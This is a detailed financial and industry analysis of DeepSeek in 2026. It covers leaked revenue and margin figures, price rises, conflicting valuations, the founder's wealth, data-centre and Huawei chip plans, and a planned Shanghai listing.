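The Information reported margins to a tenth of a percent, which suggests that its sources were reading from a document. No other newsroom seems to have obtained the accounts. 张's *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%* attributes the net loss figure to Bloomberg, but The Information's article gives the same figure in its opening lines. Caijing repeated the revenue and spending figures in early September, and 凤凰网's *消息称DeepSeek前7个月营收约4.75亿元，算力花了110亿元* (2026) shows that the magazine was quoting other media. DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment.

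Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service. Almost all of DeepSeek's revenue comes from the API, while its chatbot is free and carries no advertising, according to 张 in *报道：DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划在10月底前完成第二轮融资*. The cost of running the free chatbot probably explains the gap between the two margins. If the API brought in the whole 475 million yuan, its direct costs were about 81 million. The company's total direct costs were about 263 million, and most of the remaining 182 million was presumably spent on the chatbot.

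张 compares the 82.9 percent with OpenAI's 39 percent in the first quarter and the 63 percent that Anthropic expects for 2026. This comparison favors DeepSeek because the American figures cover whole companies, including the cost of OpenAI's free users. DeepSeek's 44.6 percent is the fairer figure to use, and is slightly above OpenAI's and well below Anthropic's.

### Why the spending exceeds the loss

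When a company buys a server, it pays upfront but spreads the cost in its accounts over the years it expects the server to last. If DeepSeek bought 5 billion yuan of servers and expected to use them for five years, it would deduct 1 billion yuan a year from its profit. Companies deduct rent sooner, although they can also spread a long lease or an advance payment over the period it covers. The 11 billion yuan includes both purchases and rent, and none of the reports gives the split.

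DeepSeek's revenue of 475 million yuan and loss of 715 million imply total costs of about 1.19 billion, including wages. It can therefore have deducted at most that much of its infrastructure spending so far, which leaves at least about 9.8 billion yuan still to be deducted. The limit would be a little higher if DeepSeek had other income, such as interest on the money it raised in June. It would not hold if the loss covers a single company and the spending covers the whole group, which is unclear from the reports.

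Spread over five years, 9.8 billion yuan is about 160 million a month. DeepSeek's total costs averaged 170 million a month from January to July, so its monthly costs could almost double without any further spending. Investors can therefore infer little about the years ahead from the fall in its loss since 2025.

### From 475 million yuan to $1 billion a year

Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, estimates that DeepSeek's annualised revenue was $12 million at the end of 2025. In mid-July 2026, The Information put it at between $400 million and nearly $500 million. On 24 September, The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* reported that it had more than doubled to $1 billion, a figure Liang had given investors himself.

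| Period | Annualised revenue | Revenue per month |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 (Sacra's estimate) | $12 million | about 7 million yuan |
| Average for January to July 2026 (leaked accounts) | $121 million | 68 million yuan |
| July report | $400–500 million | 223–279 million yuan |
| September report | $1 billion | about 560 million yuan |

At the September rate, DeepSeek earns more in one month than it did in the first seven months of the year. Its Chinese rivals' revenue has grown in a similar way. Zhipu, known internationally as Z.ai, had revenue of $142 million in the first half of 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Z.ai reports first half results, sales surge*. By September it was reporting annualised revenue of $1.8 billion, or $150 million a month.

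The July figure is harder to reconcile with the accounts. If DeepSeek earned 223 million yuan in both June and July, it earned only 29 million in the first five months, or about 6 million a month, slightly less than in December. If it earned 279 million yuan a month, it would have made more in June and July alone than the accounts show for all seven months. Steady growth from December's level would have produced about 186 million yuan in July, or $330 million annualised.

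DeepSeek may have calculated the July figure from a few very good days or weeks. It may also have counted payments rather than revenue. Developers top up a balance in advance, and a company can book that money as revenue only as they use it. The same doubts apply to the $1 billion, which no published accounts support.

### What the price rise contributed

On 17 August DeepSeek raised its API prices and began charging twice as much at peak hours as at other times. It bills by the token, a short piece of text. "Cached" input is text the system has recently processed and stored. The old prices below are calculated from the percentage increases that 智东西 lists.

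| Yuan per million tokens | Old price | New price, peak | New price, off-peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, cached input | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| V4-Flash, new input | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| V4-Flash, output | 2 | 9 | 4.5 |
| V4-Pro, cached input | 0.025 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| V4-Pro, new input | 3 | 9 | 4.5 |
| V4-Pro, output | 6 | 27 | 13.5 |

Output tokens now cost between 2.3 and 4.5 times as much as before, a range that press reports apply to prices in general. The price of uncached input rose by as little as 50%, while cached input for V4-Pro costs 12 times as much as before at peak hours.

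A customer who spread the same usage evenly between peak and off-peak hours would have paid at least 2.25 times as much after the change. DeepSeek's annualised revenue rose by a factor of 2 to 2.5, so the price rise alone could account for the whole increase, and usage may have fallen. If most usage was already off-peak, more of the increase could have come from higher usage. Liang told investors that the higher prices had not driven customers away, but customers could have stayed while buying less, moving work to off-peak hours or switching to the smaller model.

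Higher prices add revenue without adding delivery costs, so they raise profit directly. Monthly revenue of 560 million yuan would cover both the average monthly costs of the first seven months and the extra 160 million for equipment. DeepSeek may have made an accounting profit in September while spending far more cash than it took in. No one has reported such a profit, and the company's other costs have probably risen too.

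### Which valuation is which

English-language articles give at least six dollar valuations for DeepSeek.

| Dollar valuation | In yuan | Kind | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| $52 billion | 350.9 billion | post-money, first round | Korrun's filing in July |
| $70 billion | probably 480 billion | pre-money | talks in July |
| $75 billion | 500 billion | pre-money | reports from August to October |
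| $86 billion | about 579 billion | post-money | Bloomberg in November |
| $90 billion | 605.5 billion | post-money | registry shares and reported payments |
| $92 billion | 615.5 billion | post-money | press reports from 30 October |

*China’s DeepSeek eyes US$70b valuation in new talks weeks after first round* (Jiang, 2026) gives the $70 billion figure, which matches the 480 billion yuan that Bloomberg reported at the time. The $75 billion and $90 billion valuations are for the same deal, before and after adding the new money. Reports often omit this distinction. For example, The Standard's *DeepSeeks first seven month revenue surged tenfold to 475 million yuan* says only that the round "would value the firm at 500 billion yuan".

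Sacra attributes the $90 billion to the company database Crunchbase, though it still shows June's $51.82 billion at the top of its own page.

The $86 billion comes from the Bloomberg Billionaires Index, which valued DeepSeek to estimate Liang's wealth. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek Founder Liang Wenfeng Is Now Worth $55 Billion*, explains that the figure is based on a raise of roughly 100 billion yuan. Bloomberg apparently divided that sum by the new investors' share of the company. Dividing 100 billion yuan by Hangzhou Chengyan's 17.265 percent gives 579 billion yuan, or $86 billion. Using 105.5 billion yuan and all the new shares gives $90 billion, so the difference comes from rounding the amount raised, not from a change in DeepSeek's price.

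Exchange rates matter less. 金融界 converted $15 billion into 100.15 billion yuan in October, a rate of 6.68 yuan to the dollar, while conversions in July used about 6.77. That difference changes a $90 billion valuation by little more than $1 billion.

Confusing Singapore dollars with US dollars causes larger errors. The $67 billion in AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) is in Singapore dollars and equals about US$52 billion. Коммерсантъ's *Состояние основателя DeepSeek выросло до $55 млрд* (2026) cites The Straits Times and converts the 100 billion yuan raise into $19.37 billion, which is almost certainly the Singapore dollar equivalent of US$15 billion, mislabelled as US dollars.

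### The rise since June and the multiple of revenue

DeepSeek's post-money valuation rose 73 percent between the two rounds, from 350.9 billion to 605.5 billion yuan, but 105.5 billion of that increase came from the new investors' cash. The share price rose 42 percent. Nearly all of that rise had happened by early August, seven weeks after the first round closed, when Caijing reported the pre-money valuation of 500 billion yuan.

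Investors often compare young companies by dividing valuation by annualised revenue. DeepSeek's post-money valuation of $90 billion is 90 times its annualised revenue of $1 billion. The pre-money valuation, which excludes the cash raised in the round, gives a multiple of 75. When the parties agreed the price in August, annualised revenue was $500 million at most, so the pre-money multiple was at least 150. Investors who signed in October paid the same price, although reported revenue had doubled since August.

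Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion in August, according to a Bloomberg report cited by 智东西. It was aiming for a valuation of $1.5 trillion in its stock market listing, according to a November headline on 东方财富网. That is about 23 times its August annualised revenue, and the multiple is lower if revenue has grown since. CNBC put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $40 billion in August. At DeepSeek's multiple of 90, OpenAI would be worth $3.6 trillion.

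Among Chinese developers, Zhipu would need a market value of about $160 billion to match DeepSeek's multiple. MiniMax, with annualised revenue of $800 million in August, would need $72 billion. But DeepSeek lost less money than either. It lost about $107 million in seven months, while Zhipu lost $308 million in six months and MiniMax had an adjusted loss of $293 million over the same six.

### The argument over the price

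Some investors described the valuation as a long-term bet on artificial general intelligence that ordinary cash-flow models can't capture, according to 金融界's *消息称DeepSeek前7个月营收约4.75亿元，算力花了110亿元* (2026), a reprint of 凤凰网's article. 凤凰网 later softened its text to say that current cash flow can't fully determine the price of any large-model company. Either version makes the price almost impossible to test, since nobody can reliably estimate the probability that the bet will succeed.

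The commercial case begins with growth. According to Sacra's figures, annualised revenue rose about 80-fold in nine months. Weekly use of DeepSeek's models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many models, rose 34-fold between early January and late July, before the price increase. DeepSeek reported that Harness, its application for running AI agents, had 1.54 million daily users on 4 November, up from about 271,000 at the end of September.

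DeepSeek could earn more from its existing customers. Even at peak hours, it charges $3.96 per million tokens of V4-Pro output, compared with $15 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, according to 张. More than 70 percent of its computing power goes to training new models, leaving less than 30 percent to serve customers. Liang has said that increasing revenue is not currently a priority. An investor can see this as potential for growth, but second-round investors have no voting rights and so cannot vote to make him pursue it.

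The shares were also scarce, and DeepSeek could probably have charged more for them. Scarcity is weaker evidence of the business's value, because investors competing for a place in a deal may examine the company's worth less carefully. According to TMTPost, some in the Chinese industry instead stress DeepSeek's strategic value, and care most about whether it can build its own computing infrastructure and secure a leading position on Chinese-made chips.

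DeepSeek's main commercial weakness is that it gives its models away. Anyone can download them, run them and sell access. Sacra names Fireworks AI and Together AI among the companies that do. ByteDance offers DeepSeek-V4 alongside its own model in a subscription for programmers.

DeepSeek's high API margin makes this competition more attractive. Before August, its direct costs were about 17 percent of its API prices. A rival that ran the same model as cheaply could have charged half as much and still earned almost three times those costs. The price rise has since widened the margin. Few rivals may be that efficient, although DeepSeek has published some of the software it uses to run its models cheaply. So far the reported revenue suggests most customers have stayed, but the September figure came only about five weeks after the increase.

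DeepSeek also has weaknesses outside the API. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has overtaken DeepSeek's in China and has more than 157 million monthly users. Italy and South Korea have blocked or suspended DeepSeek's app. The app is free, so DeepSeek loses no direct revenue, but the restrictions could put off corporate customers. The Information also reported in October that DeepSeek had used output from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to develop a version of V4.1-Flash. The report is unconfirmed but could lead to a dispute over training data.

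Second-round investors who want a return of 10 percent a year need DeepSeek to be worth at least $120 billion by late 2029. If it then traded at 23 times annualised revenue, as Anthropic does, it would need annualised revenue of $5.2 billion, or growth of about 73 percent a year. At 10 times revenue, it would need $12 billion and growth of about 130 percent a year. Either growth rate would be slow by the standard of 2026. But the latest doubling of revenue may have come entirely from higher prices, and DeepSeek can't keep raising prices like that while other companies sell the same models.

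### What Liang is worth

Before outside investors valued DeepSeek, Bloomberg estimated Liang's fortune at about $16.7 billion. In July it raised the estimate to $36 billion, ranking him as China's eighth-richest person, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng becomes the world’s richest AI model creator* (2026). On 27 October the Hurun Research Institute, which publishes an annual list of China's richest people, ranked him seventh with 280 billion yuan, as 郑 reports. Bloomberg's November estimate was $55 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s wealth hits $55 billion after fresh funding* (2026).

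Each estimate depends mainly on how much of DeepSeek Liang owns and which valuation the compilers use. Коммерсантъ reports that his stake fell from 81.65 to 67.4 percent in the second round. The new shares account for the whole drop, which suggests that he neither bought nor sold shares in the round. The table's lower stake of 63.5 percent follows from Liu's April figure.

| Valuation used | Liang's stake | Value in billion yuan | Value in US dollars |
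|---|---|---|---|
| First round, 350.9 billion yuan | 81.65% | 287 | $43 billion |
| Bloomberg in November, 579 billion yuan | 67.4% | 390 | $58 billion |
| Registry-based, 605.5 billion yuan | 67.4% | 408 | $61 billion |
| Registry-based, 605.5 billion yuan | 63.5% | 384 | $57 billion |

Hurun's 280 billion yuan is close to the figure in the first row, so Hurun almost certainly used the first-round valuation, even though it published its list after the second round had been negotiated. Hurun's figure and Bloomberg's $55 billion are therefore estimates for different dates, and the gap between them does not mean that Liang gained $13 billion in a month.

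Compilers of rich lists may also discount unlisted shares because they are hard to sell. Bloomberg's $55 billion estimate is about 5 percent below the $58 billion in the table, which a 5 percent discount would explain if Bloomberg counted only Liang's DeepSeek stake. But he also owns a hedge fund business, so Bloomberg may have applied a larger discount to the stake and then added some value for his other assets. In July, Bloomberg's estimate was about 15 percent below the value of his stake. Bloomberg may have applied a bigger discount then, assumed a smaller stake or deducted the 20 billion yuan he reportedly put into the first round.

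Faisal links a 45 percent rise in Liang's fortune to the latest raise. Liang gained because investors agreed to a higher price than in June. The sale of new shares did not itself make him richer. It cut his stake from 81.65 percent to 67.4 percent, and at the round's price that stake was worth 408 billion yuan both before and after the new money arrived. His gain is all on paper, since the money went to DeepSeek.

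By Bloomberg's estimate, Liang is more than twice as rich as OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman ($25.5 billion) or Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (about $22 billion). The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng is world’s richest creator of AI models* (2026) attributes his lead to the unusually large share of DeepSeek he has kept.

### What he owns and what he controls

If Liang also decides how Ningbo Cheng'en votes, he controls about 99.6 percent of DeepSeek's votes while owning roughly two thirds of the company. Other owners hold the remaining third, worth about 200 billion yuan, but only the state fund among them controls any votes.

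He also decides how DeepSeek spends the 105.5 billion yuan it has just raised. That money belongs to the company rather than to him personally, and if DeepSeek paid it out as a dividend, the other owners would normally be entitled to their share of it.

The wealth estimates value Liang's shares at the price investors paid for non-voting shares. A buyer who wanted control of DeepSeek might pay more. But Liang could hardly sell two thirds of the company at the price investors paid for a sixth of it, and they paid that price in large part because they expected him to keep running it.

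## What the money is meant to buy: data centres and chips

DeepSeek apparently wants its own data centre, Huawei chips to run its models for users, Nvidia servers to train new models and, later, a chip of its own design. Outsiders know of its plans, nearly all of which concern computing, from its job advertisements, unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, Reuters and The Information, and technical details it publishes about its models. No published document describes how it will spend the 105.5 billion yuan.

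From January to July, DeepSeek's infrastructure spending averaged about 1.6 billion yuan a month. At that rate the money from the second round alone would last more than five years, so the investors have funded infrastructure spending on a much larger scale than DeepSeek's when they agreed the price.

### The campus at Ulanqab

Around the start of June, shortly before the first round closed, DeepSeek advertised for engineers to plan data centres. The advertisement offered work on infrastructure "from MW to GW", according to 华尔街见闻's *DeepSeek开招土木老哥* (2026), a reprint of an article by the technology site 量子位. Applicants needed no experience, and the job would include planning capacity and reviewing power and cooling systems. Amanda Liang's *DeepSeek hiring points to AI infrastructure ambitions beyond rented compute* (2026) also lists openings for operations engineers and delivery managers.

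DeepSeek wrote these advertisements itself, so they are good evidence that it intends to build data centres as well as rent them. But they don't include a location, and a line written to attract engineers doesn't commit the company to building a gigawatt of capacity.

Bloomberg reported on 30 July that DeepSeek was developing a one-gigawatt campus at Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia about 350 kilometres from Beijing. ServerNews's *DeepSeek построит собственный гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД во Внутренней Монголии* (2026) summarises the report. The average temperature there is about 5°C, which reduces the electricity needed for cooling, and more than a dozen companies reportedly have projects in the area. DeepSeek would own the campus and continue to rent capacity elsewhere. It hoped to open part of the site by the end of 2027 or in early 2028. The Energy Mag's *DeepSeek Plans 1-Gigawatt AI Data Center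 in Inner Mongolia* notes that DeepSeek had not announced the project and that its cost and construction schedule were unclear.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, offers a rough check on those dates. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, follows the site by satellite. According to its *Huawei Horinger* (2026), buildings there have averaged about two years from the start of the shell to full operation, and a similar Huawei building elsewhere took an estimated 550 days. If DeepSeek started its first building when Bloomberg published its report, the building would open at the end of January 2028 even at the faster pace. It could open in 2027 only if work was already under way.

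The full gigawatt would take longer. 华尔街见闻 warns that developers can put up the buildings and install the chips in one or two years but wait five to eight years for the grid connection and supplies. It gives no source for those figures, and construction at Horinger was faster, at least on a smaller scale. Huawei's first building there was running 20 months after land clearing began, and the site reached 170 megawatts in less than three years.

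### 160,000 chips and a gigawatt

In early September, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at the campus. The chips would provide only part of the campus's eventual capacity, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). DeepSeek wants them for inference and currently has no plans to train models on them. The company has not confirmed the plan, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

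A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor or the average demand of an industrial city of a million people. Before the AI boom, very large data centres typically had a capacity of 50 to 100 megawatts. Developers measure the size of AI campuses by power capacity because the electricity supply limits how many machines can run there. Power capacity is a poor guide to how much computing the machines will do, because that depends on the chips.

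Huawei publishes the power consumption of the equipment that holds the 950DT, so it is possible to estimate how much of the gigawatt would go to 160,000 chips.

| Basis | Power per chip | 160,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Atlas 950 cabinet: 64 chips, about 100 kW | 1.56 kW | 250 MW |
| Huawei's Atlas 650E server: 8 chips, at most 14.5 kW | 1.81 kW | 290 MW |
| Epoch AI's projection for the next Horinger building: 76,000 chips, 135 MW | 1.78 kW | 284 MW |

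Connecting the cabinets takes more equipment. The American site Tom's Hardware reports that a system of 8,192 chips has 128 computing cabinets and 32 for communications. If a communications cabinet drew as much power as a computing cabinet, which is probably an overestimate, the 250 megawatts in the first row would rise to about 313. Cooling and electrical losses might add another 20 to 30 percent. The 160,000 chips would then need between 300 and 400 megawatts, or about a third of the campus's power.

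A 950DT has about half the computing power of an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, by Epoch AI's conversion. The 160,000 chips in DeepSeek's cluster would therefore equal about 78,000 H100s, slightly less than Huawei already has at Horinger.

### How much the round could pay for

Estimates of the cost vary more than estimates of the power. The next table assumes that DeepSeek spends the whole round on the campus, borrows nothing and pays 6.7 yuan per dollar.

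| Cost assumption | Cost of one gigawatt | Share covered by 105.5 billion yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's estimate for the most advanced chips, $50 billion | 335 billion yuan | 31% |
| Epoch AI's figures for Horinger, about $38 million per megawatt | 255 billion yuan | 41% |
| 457,000 chips at $20,000 each, with everything else costing as much again | 122 billion yuan | 86% |

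ServerNews quotes Huang's figure, which is for a site full of Nvidia's best equipment, but adds that AI data centres usually cost much less in China than in the United States. Epoch AI's figure is for a Huawei site, but it comes to almost exactly $38 million per megawatt at every stage of construction, whichever chips Huawei installed. Epoch AI therefore appears to have applied a standard rate rather than estimated what Huawei paid.

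The estimate in the last row is based on the number and price of the chips. If 160,000 chips need 350 megawatts, a gigawatt would supply about 457,000. Epoch AI says that nobody has an authoritative price for the 950DT and assumes about $20,000 per chip. Doubling the chip bill to cover servers, networks, buildings and power equipment is only a guess. If they tripled it instead, the round would cover 57 percent of the campus's cost.

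The planned Huawei cluster is easier to afford. AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026), an English newsletter item based on a Taiwanese report, values the order at $2.56 billion, or $16,000 a chip. The chips would cost about 17 billion yuan at that price and 21 billion at Epoch AI's $20,000, or 16 to 20 percent of the round. The round could pay for even the complete installation, which would cost about 72 billion yuan at Epoch AI's rate per megawatt, but hardly for the whole campus as well as training servers, salaries and a cash reserve.

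### What limits Huawei's output

DeepSeek wants more of Huawei's best chips than Huawei can supply. Shortages of advanced memory and other parts limit this year's production of the 950DT to the hundreds of thousands, according to 凤凰网's *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026). Huawei also has other customers and wants to export a few of the chips, so filling DeepSeek's order could take more than a year.

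The scarce part is high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. A model has to read its parameters from memory again for each new piece of text it produces, so slow memory holds back even a fast processor. China's CXMT has only recently begun making this kind of memory in quantity, and American controls restrict imports. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei can make about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, some 240,000 of them with Chinese memory and 80,000 with smuggled memory. DeepSeek's order equals half of that estimated total.

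But the campus won't be ready for the chips before late 2027. If delivery takes a little over a year, most of them would reach Ulanqab at about the right time, and memory should be less scarce by then. Epoch AI relies on forecasts that CXMT will increase the wafers it starts processing for high-bandwidth memory from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 55,000 a month a year later. The shortage hurts DeepSeek more in the meantime, while it has to run its service on whatever chips it can get or rent.

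DeepSeek's success has added to the competition for these chips, because other companies can also run its models. Before V4's release, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent were ordering hundreds of thousands of new Huawei chips, partly to sell V4 through their own cloud services, according to the Korean news site Digital Today, which cites The Information. Tencent is therefore competing for chips with a company it partly owns. Zhipu will be another rival, as it is planning a one-gigawatt site that uses only Chinese chips.

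### Nvidia servers at five times the price

The Information gave a rise in server prices as one reason for doubling the round. The price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from 15 million to about 19 million yuan. The new price is more than five times what such a server costs in most countries, TMTPost reports. It would reduce the number of servers that 105.5 billion yuan could buy from about 7,000, with 56,000 chips in total, to about 5,550, with 44,000 chips.

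The B300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which American export controls keep out of the official Chinese market. Buyers there pay more because the chips are scarce and the sellers take a risk. It is unclear from the leak whether DeepSeek buys B300 servers or rents them, but their price in China would be an odd reason to raise more money if it did neither.

American officials believe DeepSeek got around the controls by using Blackwell chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to ServerNews. InfoMoney's *DeepSeek, startup chinesa de IA, monta datacenter bilionário de 1 GW* (2026), a Portuguese edition of Bloomberg's July article, also mentions accusations that DeepSeek used banned Nvidia chips. ServerNews doesn't give evidence for the allegation or a reply from DeepSeek. The concern about B300 prices makes the allegation more believable, but that concern comes from unnamed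 sources and doesn't show how any particular chips reached DeepSeek.

Huawei's chips are much cheaper for inference. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that Nvidia's GB300, a system built around the B300 processor, handles about three times as much inference per chip as Huawei's 950DT. DeepSeek would therefore need roughly 50,000 Nvidia chips to do the work of its 160,000 Huawei chips. At 19 million yuan for eight chips, they would cost about 119 billion yuan, more than the entire round.

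For training, by contrast, Cunningham estimates that one GB300 is equivalent to eight to ten 950DTs. Ten 950DTs cost about 1.3 million yuan before adding servers and networks, while one B300 and its share of the server cost 2.4 million. The B300 option is therefore less than twice as expensive, and the extra equipment for the 950DTs would narrow the gap.

Nvidia's systems are also more dependable for training. In 2025 DeepSeek reportedly failed to complete a successful training run of its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site. The problems included unstable performance, slow connections between chips and gaps in Huawei's software, according to Tom's Hardware. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept the Huawei chips for inference. Later Ascend chips may do better, but the reported plan for Ulanqab suggests that DeepSeek isn't relying on that.

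The US government could ease the shortage by letting Nvidia sell more chips to China, but DeepSeek can't base its plans on that. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that opposes such sales, calculates that three million H200s, which are older Nvidia chips, would give China more computing power than it could produce itself before 2028 or 2029.

### What already runs on Huawei chips

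According to the unverified transcript that went viral in July, Liang told investors that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips. The allocated chips may not all have been delivered. Cunningham finds the four-to-one ratio reasonable for inference. If the allocation figure is right, the Ulanqab order is ten times as large.

V4 was the first DeepSeek model planned for this hardware from the start. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), writing for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describe it as partly designed for inference on Ascend chips. DeepSeek said that a shortage of advanced computing limited how many requests V4-Pro, the larger version, could handle. It expected to cut the price substantially once Huawei shipped its Ascend 950 systems in volume, according to 电脑商情在线's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026). DeepSeek's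 statement is stronger evidence of a shortage than any leak, because few companies like to tell customers they can't serve them properly. In August, DeepSeek raised the price instead, and the higher peak rate gave customers a reason to move work to times when its machines had spare capacity.

On 1 December DeepSeek published DeepInfer's code for Ascend, the software it uses to run its models on Huawei's chips. The company said V4.1 Flash was already serving large numbers of users this way, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) and other outlets. Chu (2026) reports in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code for Huawei's Ascend* that DeepSeek believes its own business has proven that Chinese chips can deliver inference "at the highest standards".

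It backed this up with measurements from two hours that day (Faisal, 2026, *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950*). Half of all requests got the first piece of their answer within 277 milliseconds, and text then arrived at about 138 tokens a second. Each chip brought in about 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices.

Anyone with the same hardware can run the code and test the speeds. DeepSeek did not publish the number of chips or the share of its traffic they handle, so "large numbers" could mean most of its users or a modest minority. The two hours may also have been unusually favourable. But the announcement shows that 950DTs had reached DeepSeek and were serving paying customers by December, which was not clear from the reports about Ulanqab.

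DeepSeek's September revenue gives a rough idea of how many chips the business needs. A chip that earned 118 yuan an hour all month would bring in about 86,000 yuan, so about 6,500 such chips would have been enough to earn September's 560 million yuan. The real number must be higher, because demand rises and falls during the day and the free chatbot uses chips without bringing in revenue. Even so, 160,000 chips earning at the same rate would bring in about 165 billion yuan a year, nearly 25 times September's annualised revenue.

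Token counts can overstate how many chips DeepSeek needs, because agents repeatedly send the same long documents and instructions, and the system can reuse most of its earlier work. According to a 第一财经 headline of 5 November, DeepSeek's agent application Harness was processing 92 trillion tokens a day. In the summer Cunningham had put total demand from DeepSeek's paying customers at 3 to 10 trillion. In the December measurements, 97.2 percent of the input was repeated material of this sort, 凤凰网 reports. A fully loaded chip took in almost 930,000 input tokens a second, counting the reused ones. At that speed about 1,150 chips could take in 92 trillion tokens a day, though DeepSeek would need others to write the answers and spare ones for busy hours.

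### A chip of its own

Reuters reported on 7 July that DeepSeek was developing its own inference chip to lower its costs and its dependence on Nvidia and other foreign suppliers (summarised in Wu, 2026, *DeepSeek begins in-house AI chip development to cut reliance on NVIDIA*). The work had begun about a year earlier and was still at an early stage. DeepSeek had approached experienced chip engineers privately instead of advertising, and was working on the chip's architecture, testing and software. DeepSeek did not comment. ServerNews calls it a training chip, but that contradicts the account based on Reuters and is probably a mistake.

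A company with one family of models can justify an inference chip more easily than a training chip. During training, thousands of chips repeatedly calculate changes to the same model and exchange the results, so one slow or broken chip can hold up all the others. Researchers also keep changing how they train, so a training chip and its software have to handle methods that didn't exist when the chip was designed. A finished model's calculations are known in advance. Separate groups of chips can run separate copies of it, so a failure affects only the users of one copy. DeepSeek could therefore start with a few hundred of its own chips and leave everything else on Huawei's.

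Whether designing its own chip saves DeepSeek money also depends on how many it uses. Suppose, for illustration, that the design costs 2 billion yuan and each chip then costs 40,000 yuan less than one bought from Huawei. DeepSeek would recover the design cost after 50,000 chips. A developer with a small service would never use that many, but one with a campus for several hundred thousand chips easily could.

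Wu's summary of the Reuters report doesn't name a manufacturer. SMIC is the obvious candidate, since Huawei now relies heavily on it to make Ascend processors. Export controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced production machines, and Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best process fits only half as many transistors into a given area as the process Nvidia will use for its next chips. A DeepSeek chip made by SMIC would therefore probably compete with Huawei's chips rather than Nvidia's.

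It would also need the same scarce memory. Epoch AI expects Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba to compete with Huawei for CXMT's output, and DeepSeek would be competing with them too. The investments by a fund linked to SMIC and by CXMT's chairman might help DeepSeek secure a share, but they don't increase the supply. DeepSeek could avoid part of the problem by designing a chip only for reading users' input, which depends less on fast memory. Huawei did this with the Ascend 950PR, which apparently doesn't use high-bandwidth memory.

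According to Wu, a chip usually takes well over a year to get from architecture to mass production. DeepSeek's chip project was still at an early stage in July 2026, a year after it began, so it is unlikely to produce chips in quantity before 2028. That is too late for the first part of Ulanqab but could be in time for later parts. Some chip projects never produce a usable product, so the Huawei order makes sense even if DeepSeek expects its own chip to work.

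### Money or chips

TMTPost argued after the round that DeepSeek was more likely to run short of computing power next than of money. The evidence supports this for inference over the coming year. The Huawei order costs at most a fifth of the round but may take more than a year to arrive. Each extra chip would also pay for itself quickly if DeepSeek could keep it busy, so the company would have reason to buy all it could get. A 950DT earning 118 yuan an hour would recover an assumed price of 134,000 yuan in about seven weeks, or in about three months if the rest of the installation costs as much again.

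More money still helps DeepSeek with training, because it can buy more B300 servers. They sell in China for 19 million yuan each, about five times what a buyer abroad pays. Buying them also carries a legal and political risk that money cannot remove, and a tighter American crackdown on smuggling could make them unobtainable.

If DeepSeek builds out the whole gigawatt, money could become the tighter limit again, since Chinese memory makers should be producing more by then. The remaining two thirds of the campus would cost about 80 to 170 billion yuan, using the two lower estimates above, and DeepSeek would have to fund that from revenue, loans or new investors.

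Demand could also run short before either. DeepSeek's revenue would have to grow enormously to keep 160,000 chips in use at December's prices, while Tencent, Alibaba and others sell the same open models from their own data centres. DeepSeek doesn't have to equip the whole campus at once, so it can adjust. If Huawei delivers late or customers don't come, much of the 105.5 billion yuan will stay in the bank, where it can serve as the reserve DeepSeek reportedly wanted against an AI slump.

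## The planned stock market listing

The second round can pay for the first Huawei cluster at Ulanqab but not for the whole campus, and a stock market listing is one way to raise the rest. DeepSeek has not announced a listing, but since July several newsrooms have reported that it is preparing one on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. By early December, the press had not reported an application or the start of "tutoring", the formal preparation required before applying. An application before the end of 2026 is therefore unlikely, but a listing in 2027 remains possible.

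### The signs so far

In July, The Information reported that DeepSeek planned to list in Shanghai. According to a column by 字母AI on 钛媒体, which cites foreign coverage, DeepSeek wanted to finish its accounts by the end of December and would apply in late 2026 or early 2027, depending on when they were ready.

On 9 September Reuters reported, citing two people, that DeepSeek had chosen CITIC Securities, one of China's largest investment banks, for its listing and might apply before the end of the year. The newspaper 21世纪经济报道 confirmed the choice with its own source, who said that CITIC Securities had begun due diligence but that the two sides had not signed a tutoring agreement, according to 金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO* (2026). The newspaper 每日经济新闻 also confirmed the choice with a source, according to 郭文青 of 潮新闻.

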